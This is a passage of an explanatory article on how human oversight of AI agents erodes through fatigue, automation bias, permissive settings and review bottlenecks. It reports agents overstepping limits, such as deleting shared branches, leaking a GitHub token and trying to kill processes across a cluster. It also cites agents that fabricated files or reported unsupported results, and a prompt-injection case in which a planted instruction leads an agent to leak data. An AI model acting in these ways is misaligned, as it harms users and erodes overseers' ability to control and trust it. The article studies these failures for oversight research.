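# How human review of AI erodes without resistance from the AI

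## What does human review of AI do, and when has it eroded?

Human review of AI means a person examines an AI system's action or output and can stop, change or reject it. Programmers do this when they read code a model has written before using it, and recruiters do it when they check an automated ranking of applicants before sending rejections. Governments and companies rely on it heavily. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and that the makers of commercial chatbots tell users to check the answers. They add that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

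Human review of AI erodes when it stops a smaller share of serious AI errors than it used to, even if the official procedure hasn't changed. This can happen because reviewers get tired, the AI produces more than anyone has time to read, the work becomes too hard for reviewers to check, or managers decide that checking costs too much.

### Four kinds of review

Some review happens before an AI acts. An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps by itself, such as running commands or editing files. In March 2026, the default settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required the user to approve every file write and every shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Passing a proposed action to a person instead of letting it run automatically is called escalation. A reviewer who refuses a harmful action prevents the harm, but has to judge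 a single step before the rest of the task is finished. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans have started in "auto mode", where a second model screens the actions and a person sees far fewer of them.

People also check finished work. In code review, for example, a second programmer reads a change before it enters the shared code. The reviewer can now see the whole change, but there is more to read, and the reviewer may not understand it. Manheim and Homewood (2025) observe in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that even the active developers of a complex system often do not understand what a code change will affect. If the work is already in use, a check helps only if someone can still undo the damage, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent transfer.

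A less obvious kind of review happens during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One of those signals came from users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A careless rating lets one bad answer through and also shifts the answers the model later gives other people.

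Finally, developers assess a model before release. OpenAI has used automated test sets, safety evaluations, attempts by internal and external testers to provoke bad behaviour, and trials with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talk to the model to see whether anything seems wrong. A mistake that gets past this assessment reaches every user at once.

### Measuring erosion

The four kinds of review have a common structure. Someone has to look at the faulty item, recognise the fault, and get something done about it. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a simple metric for organisations that have no better one. For human review the product is:

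share of serious errors stopped = share of work examined × detection rate × chance that an objection leads to action

The detection rate is the share of serious errors that a reviewer recognises among those put before them.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 items, 10 of which contain a serious error. Reviewers examine 60% of the items, recognise 50% of the serious errors they see, and get a correction 90% of the time when they object. On average they stop 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.7 errors, and 7.3 get through. Two years later, the company's written policy is still that a person reviews the AI's output, but reviewers examine 30% of the items, recognise 20% of the serious errors they see, and get a correction 80% of the time when they object. With the same number of items and errors, they now stop an average of 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48 errors, and about 9.5 get through.

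These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that errors are spread evenly over the work. If reviewers pick out the riskiest 30% of items, they may see most of the serious errors, so reading less is not necessarily erosion. The terms also affect each other. A rule that people must examine everything raises coverage, but it may tire them and lower the detection rate. Stopping a smaller share of errors also does not necessarily increase harm. If a better model makes one serious error where the old one made ten, fewer errors get through even with the weaker review. But the organisation is then relying on the model's low error rate, and has little protection if that rate rises again.

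A reviewer's detection rate also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them to control the errors. Workers caught 82% of slips such as mixed-up digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, and only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. An organisation that tested its reviewers on typing mistakes would overestimate how well they catch errors of the last kind.

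OpenAI's experience in April 2025 illustrates the last term of the product. Before the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated evaluations looked good and the users in the trial liked the new version. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout. The testers had detected the problem only partially, since they had not identified it as sycophancy, but the company gave their objection less weight than its metrics. It has since committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good.

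### Why review matters when no model is hostile

An AI can do damage without being hostile. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it found. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as taking a shared resource for a private test copy. In a prompt injection, a hostile outsider plants instructions in a web page or file and misleads the agent into following them. Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see this in practice, though it evaluated every model for it.

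Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents with its agents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another agent uploaded an engineer's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes both incidents to overeagerness, which it considers hard to catch because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving.

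Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. Claude had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated screen stopped Claude. Manual approval does not always stop harmful actions. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, meaning damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Because these sessions had already been flagged, the rate for ordinary use is presumably much lower.

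Blocking the action works against all four causes, as Anthropic notes, and the person who blocks it does not need to know which one caused it. Erosion therefore risks more than everyday accidents, because a reviewer who no longer catches a deletion by an overeager model is unlikely to catch the same deletion by a misaligned one.

### Where erosion ends and subversion begins

Erosion covers only cases in which the model does not conceal anything from reviewers, resist correction or target the people who check it. Doing any of these things to evade, deceive or disable reviewers is deliberate subversion. Writers on AI risk draw a similar line between passive loss of control, where people stop exercising oversight, and active loss of control, where an AI undermines it. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve an agent's requests without paying attention, which is erosion. They also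 cite research on agents that hid a failure from the user by fabricating files or reporting unsupported results, which falls outside this definition.

This distinction is clear in principle but can be hard to apply. If an agent wrongly reports that all the tests have passed, it may have misread the results, or it may have written the report to get past the reviewer. The report reads the same either way, and the reviewer will miss the problem if nobody opens the results. A useful check is whether the review would still have failed if the AI had been indifferent to whether anyone was looking. It would have in the case of a tired programmer who approves a plainly visible command to delete a database.

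### Automation bias, rubber-stamping and the irony of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People follow bad advice (errors of commission), and they miss problems that the machine did not flag (errors of omission). Researchers can measure the bias by counting how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing a wrong suggestion, a method *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses for the diagnosis of tissue samples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias from aviation and medical diagnosis, and adds that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers who had to enter a correction for each figure they rejected made fewer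 rejections and missed more errors. They also spoiled fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and a bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. The bias can also affect a review before the reviewer starts reading. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of an AI that links a code change to the wrong problem report. The programmer accepts the link unchecked, and the system then picks reviewers with the wrong expertise.

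Rubber-stamping is approving something without an examination that could have led to rejection. It differs from automation bias, in which a reviewer can defer to the machine even after examining its output carefully. Rubber-stamping can result from approval fatigue, a decline in scrutiny after a long run of approval requests, or from a workload that leaves no time to examine each item. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day, or 21 pages a minute. A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping. Users of coding agents approve nearly every request, but in the example of 10 serious errors in 1,000 items, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

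Data protection law imposes extra duties when decisions are made without real human involvement, so it has had to define what counts as involvement. European guidelines say that organisations cannot escape these duties by "fabricating human involvement". In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) requires a reviewer to have the authority to alter the decision, the training to understand the system's limits, and the relevant data, and to review the decision before it takes effect. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* drew on evidence from more than 30 employers and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. Most had thought that their tools only supported human decisions, according to a summary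 by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not show how common the practice is, but it does show that an organisation can lose human review without noticing.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft where designers automated whatever they could and left a human operator to monitor the system and take over when something went wrong. Skills fade without use, so the operator becomes less prepared for the rare emergencies that require a takeover. Vigilance studies had also found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed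 the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is now happening with AI agents, and that overseeing them erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Their work is a position paper, and much of the evidence on lost skills is still early. The half-hour limit may not apply to AI agents, because reading an agent's code is a different task from watching a dial. The point about practice applies more easily, since a programmer who has stopped writing code gets fewer chances to learn how it goes wrong, and a more reliable agent provides fewer errors to learn from. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

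## How much do people catch when they approve an agent's actions one by one?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. That rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous commands they catch. A perfect reviewer would also approve almost everything if dangerous commands are rare, and the 3% of prompts that users reject may or may not include the dangerous ones.

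To measure how often reviewers catch dangerous requests, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. In ordinary use nobody knows this for certain, because approval of a harmful command looks like any other in the log if the damage stays hidden. Researchers therefore insert known faults, called planted errors, and check whether reviewers catch them.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

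Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring.

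Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automated classifier that screens actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that it allowed.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce a fall like this.

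More surprisingly, testers who had only just started still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failures. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, or not understood what the commands would do. Another difficulty, according to Mitchell and colleagues, is that the person overseeing an agent is usually also its user. That person wants the task finished, and approving the next step is the quickest way to finish it.

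### Problems with the design

Anthropic published these results in the article that announced auto mode as the new default, so it had an interest in a low score for manual approval. A command whose text is clearly dangerous should be relatively easy for a person to spot, which makes the human result look worse. But it should also be easy for a classifier that reads the text, so the 89% may not carry over to subtler cases.

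The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer who could lose a week's work has a reason to read the prompt, while a tester in an artificial environment may correctly assume that nothing bad can happen. However, knowing about the evaluation may have made some testers more careful. On balance, the study probably understates how much people catch when the files are their own, but nobody knows by how much.

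The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study did not observe anyone getting worse. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, or their tasks may have produced more routine requests. They may also have been close to finishing and keen to leave. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor timed the swap at random, which would have removed some of these differences.

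The experiment also measured what people did, and a careful expert may be able to do much better. In an earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The company still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### What users do with their own projects

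Data from ordinary use avoid the problem of artificial stakes, but they cannot provide a detection rate. The users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are evidently willing to disagree with an agent. Plans are easier to judge than a line of shell code, and they arrive less often. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they spot danger.

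Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. 5% had a rule that allows any shell command. Another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data too. The share of users with standing rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

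These settings reduce the share of the agent's work that anyone examines. Even a user who carefully reads every remaining prompt will not see a dangerous command that a standing rule has allowed.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle permission requests. How closely they checked requests varied with their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference, and that tools should not treat it as settled consent. If a tired user clicks "don't ask again" to stop the prompts, the tool treats that click as settled consent.

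*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and judged that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. These reports cannot show how often review fails, because people rarely report harmful commands that they noticed and refused.

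Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in the flagged sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and a model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Severe unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, compared with 6.3% of the manual approval sessions. Manual approval did worse at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

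This comparison is weak evidence that manual approval causes more harm, because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. A developer might choose manual approval when working on a live database, where mistakes are more serious. The flagging could also distort the result. If the safety systems flagged sessions in which the classifier had blocked a dangerous action, those sessions would add to auto mode's total of flagged sessions without adding harm.

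### Results from independent experiments

Two smaller experiments found that people caught considerably more than Anthropic's testers did, but still let a large share through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Yan registered the main analyses in advance and ran the study without a sponsor.

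In one group, 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They spent about eight seconds on each decision and stopped 60% of the actions that went too far, approving 96 of 238. They also allowed 94% of the actions that the tasks required. Some of the 96 approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the help. Excluding that action, the group stopped 68%. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it delete the timesheet.

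In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, 6 of them malicious. Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. They approved 66 of their 120 malicious requests and stopped the other 45%.

Paying more attention would not always have helped the reviewers. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier, which the approval prompt does not show. Two thirds of the malicious requests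 were of this type.

Other volunteers received more information. Approval of malicious requests fell from 55% to 43% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also included the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. It fell to 24% when the interface connected the relevant steps in a single statement about what the action would do. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the last improvement could be due to chance. The extra information also slowed decisions, from a median of 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds with the connected version, and volunteers approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

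| Experiment | People approving each action | Harmful or excessive requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people without a software background | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The three percentages measure different things. An unwanted call to an airport is much less serious than a dangerous shell command, and the participants had different skills. The frequency of bad requests probably also matters. When half of the requests are malicious, people soon learn to expect them. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, and they are presumably rarer in real use than in either of the small experiments. Anthropic's design is closer to real work in this respect, although its testers had less at stake.

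Together, the experiments make it hard to defend manual approval as a reliable barrier, but they don't support 13.6% as a general estimate of what people catch. The figure could be substantially higher for developers protecting their own work, and lower for errors less obvious than the ones Anthropic planted.

Developers' own accounts suggest that many approve agents' actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. About 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or connected tools.

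Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were hardly different, and 61% of them often approved some actions without close review. Reading the finished code carefully cannot show everything the agent did. If it sent a password to an outside server, the code may contain no trace of that. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

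These answers may understate the problem, since people do not always notice when their attention slips. In a preliminary study of 12 users, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants could describe periods of reduced oversight but might not recognise them at the time.

### Is fatigue the cause?

Approval fatigue develops over time, so a single low detection rate cannot establish it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it in public software projects. They analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, so these reviewers were judging finished work rather than single actions, but fatigue could occur in both.

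Reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' pull requests in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. When Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience, the average number of comments on specific lines was 22% lower in the most experienced tenth than in the least experienced. Over the same period, the approval rate for pull requests written by humans in the same projects declined, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

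Yu and colleagues think that habituation fits this pattern best. But they planted no errors and did not measure whether the agents' code had improved. The agents' developers updated them during the study, and if the code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Better code would also draw fewer comments, because it needs fewer corrections. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, though probably more because the queue grew than because reviewers read more slowly.

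Medicine has a longer record of the same problem. Software in hospitals and clinics warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them of tests and vaccinations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. Like an approval rate, an override rate doesn't show how many of the decisions were mistakes. Many overrides are justified, but some have contributed to medication errors and deaths.

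Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians might become overloaded by the number of alerts and the effort of finding the useful ones. Or they might become desensitised, so that a new alert loses its effect as they get used to it.

The records mostly supported the overload explanation. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also dropped by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians with more patients or visits were no less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although an earlier study found that responses to one type of alert fell from about 50% to 35%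 over 36 weeks.

Other clinical research links frequent alerts to less attention. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. Some of that evidence is self-reported, and nurses with more alerts may have had harder shifts. In the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts found mainly negative effects. Staff in some hospitals disabled alarms, much as users of coding agents turn off permission checks.

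The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing messages that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. An agent's approval prompts have the same problem when they interrupt a programmer who is thinking about a different part of the project.

A clinical alert tells the doctor that something may be wrong, whereas most permission prompts ask about safe actions and leave the user to find the exception. If anything, this should make permission prompts easier to ignore. The clinical evidence therefore makes approval fatigue plausible, but it also suggests that a long run of uninformative prompts harms review more than a long working day does.

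Yan's experiment suggests that showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to help them catch more. In a second group, a model handled routine actions and passed only 10 of the 18 to the participants, including all 7 excessive ones. These participants approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged all 18 actions. A third group wrote their own rules for when the assistant should ask. They saw 10.9 prompts on average and approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them.

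Perhaps people relaxed because they believed the system or their own rules had already dealt with the worst cases. The third group's figure is less certain than the others, because the participants' rules determined which actions they saw, and Yan recruited some participants directly into that group. A session of 18 actions may be too short to tire anyone, so the benefit of fewer prompts might appear only over a longer period.

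### Can more approval requests make an agent less safe?

If every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about everything could be worse than asking about a selection. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. The reviewer's reliability depends on how many requests they have already handled:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

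Here l is the position of a request in the reviewer's workload, C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring, and r(l) is the chance of catching a dangerous action at that position. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

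Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If it escalates all 500, the reviewer's average reliability is:

(25 × 1 + 23.6 + 435 × 0.2) / 500 ≈ 0.27

The 23.6 is the sum of the reliabilities for requests 26 to 65. The reviewer sees every dangerous action but catches only about 27% of them.

Now suppose an automated filter selects 50 actions that contain 80% of the dangerous ones. Over 50 requests the reviewer's average reliability is 87%, so the reviewer catches 0.8 × 0.87, or about 70%, of all dangerous actions. The 20% of dangerous actions that the filter misses run without human review, but this loss is much smaller than the gain from a fresher reviewer.

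The result depends on how well the filter selects dangerous actions. A random selection of 50 actions would include only 10% of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer would catch fewer than 9% of all dangerous actions. In this example, the filter has to select at least 31% of the dangerous actions for reviewing 50 requests to be safer than reviewing 500.

Safety therefore rises and then falls as the agent escalates more actions. At first, escalating more puts dangerous actions in front of a reviewer who is still alert. Past a certain point, the additional requests are mostly routine, and they tire the reviewer while exposing few dangerous actions. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would catch the most.

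Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, with risk scores mostly from a language model. When the reviewer could handle 25 requests before tiring (C = 25), the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. With C = 50, the best policy escalated 72% and let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when everything was escalated. Turan chose difficult cases on purpose and labelled two thirds of them as needing approval or blocking, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work. The labels are also debatable, because three simulated reviewers, played by a language model with different attitudes to risk, agreed only moderately about which actions were dangerous.

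Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption, and no study has fitted it to human data. The inverted U follows from that assumption, not from observations of how people behave. The formula also leaves out rest, so the reviewer never recovers. It treats useless and informative prompts as equally tiring, although the clinical findings suggest that they are not.

Turan's numbers also look optimistic. The reviewer starts with perfect reliability and never drops below 20%, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. As a rough check, if reviewers caught 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, escalating all 500 actions would catch about 6% of the dangerous ones. Escalating only the filtered 50 would catch about 14%, which is better but still lets about six in seven through.

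An experiment could measure how error detection changes with the number of approvals by randomly assigning people to different numbers of routine prompts before showing them the same planted error. Participants would need to work on projects they cared about, and some should get breaks to show how quickly attention recovers. Until someone does this, a company setting an approval policy can reasonably assume that extra prompts have a downside, but it has no measurement of how many it takes before they start to do harm.

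## What happens when AI produces more than people can read?

Even a reviewer who never got tired could read only so much in a day. If a software team has a combined 20 hours a day for review and needs 30 minutes to check a change properly, it can check 40 changes a day. If the team starts using AI agents and submits 90 changes a day, checking them all properly would take 45 hours. Unless it finds another 25 hours a day, the team has to cut the time per change to about 13 minutes, leave 56% of the changes unread, or let a queue build up.

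Suppose a 30-minute reading catches half of the serious errors in a change. If the team reads 40 changes properly and accepts the other 50 unread, it catches 40/90 × 50%, or about 22%, of all serious errors. Reviewers still catch half of the serious errors in the changes they read, but they read a smaller share of the changes than before.

Skimming keeps the share of changes examined at 100% but lowers the detection rate. The size of the drop depends on how quickly reviewers find errors. If every half hour of reading catches half of the remaining errors, a 13-minute reading catches 1 − 0.5^(13.3/30), or about 27%, which is slightly better than reading 40 changes properly. But a reviewer may need ten minutes to work out what a change is for. If the detection rate then rises steadily to 50% over the other 20 minutes, a 13-minute reading includes only about three minutes of checking and catches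 8%. Skimming is therefore a much worse choice for large changes to unfamiliar code than for small changes to code the reviewer knows.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* sets out a ten-minute routine in which the reviewer looks for weakened tests, searches for duplicated functions, follows the most important piece of logic from input to output, and checks security. At that rate, the team could review all 90 changes in 15 hours. But the reviewer follows only one path through the code, and GitHub gives no figure for how many errors the routine catches.

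The number of errors also grows with the amount of work. If one change in 100 contains a serious error, the team used to let two serious errors through every ten days. When it reads 40 changes out of 90, it lets seven through in the same period. Output has grown by a factor of 2.25, and the number of missed errors has grown by a factor of 3.5.

If the team lets the queue grow, review does not erode, because a reviewer still spends 30 minutes on each change before it enters the product. But the queue grows by 50 changes a day, so after 20 working days 1,000 changes are waiting. A change submitted then will wait 25 working days, while other changes alter the code around it.

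*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a similar problem on a team at Google Cloud. One proposed change was too large for any single reviewer to understand. The team split it into a chain of smaller changes that had to wait for each other, and by the end of the week the main version of the code no longer worked. The team now approves some changes on the condition that they pass their tests, which avoids a wait of up to 12 hours for a colleague in another time zone.

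### How much there is to read

In an October 2026 filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Engineers each contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If an engineer spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take more than 22 hours a day.

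Anthropic sells Claude and was about to sell shares, so it had a reason to publish high numbers. The share of code that AI writes also depends on what counts as code. When Anthropic's chief executive defended a similar 90% claim in 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of lines in the company's shared code nearer 50%, though the share could be close to 90% if the count included anything useful, such as scripts that people run once. More lines do not necessarily mean more software, because a model may use more of them for the same job, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines.

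Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This requires less of the human than review does, since a programmer can steer a change by telling an agent what to build and never open the result.

Outside the AI companies, 45% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Half of the respondents said that each developer now opened at least 25% more pull requests, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written.

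### When firms let the queue grow

The broadest independent evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), which followed about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, supplied the data but checked the manuscript only for proprietary information. A Stripe fellowship, a Harvard programme and Schmidt Sciences funded the work. Firms adopted AI agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not.

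After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks they finished did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes the same version of the paper as finding that submitted pull requests took 49% longer to be merged into the shared code. Reviewers also requested changes on nearly twice the share of pull requests and wrote 35% more comments per pull request.

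A November version of the paper covers 655 firms up to August 2026. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, it found that pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer and that reviews took almost 60% longer. Firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it, so coding labour fell by an estimated 23% and review labour rose by an estimated 43%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a surge in code by rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

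Reviewers who ask for changes twice as often are evidently reading, but their detection rate is unknown because no errors were planted to test them. If agents tripled the number of errors, reviewers could object twice as often and still miss a larger share than before. The flat rate of bug reports is evidence against this, but bug reports don't include security flaws that nobody has noticed. Woodruff adds that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

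Firms also cannot expand review just by hiring, because new employees need time to learn the code first. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 83% of reviews. The figure would have been 17% if firms had assigned reviewers at random.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap between code and finished software among individual developers, and attributes it to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it. According to a vendor's summary of the paper, Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), agents produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub.

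Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard production formula with that elasticity and equal weights,

output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When AI effort and human effort are both 1, output is 1. If AI effort rises to 8 while human effort stays at 1, output rises to only about 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows how a huge increase in code could lead to a modest increase in software.

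The result concerns human effort, which includes much more than reading code, but Hyrax presents it as confirmation that review is the constraint. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code take up 25–35% of software development. The rest goes to review, debugging, meetings, documentation and working out what the software should do.

### When changes go unread

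In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed what followed, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data and took no part in the analysis.

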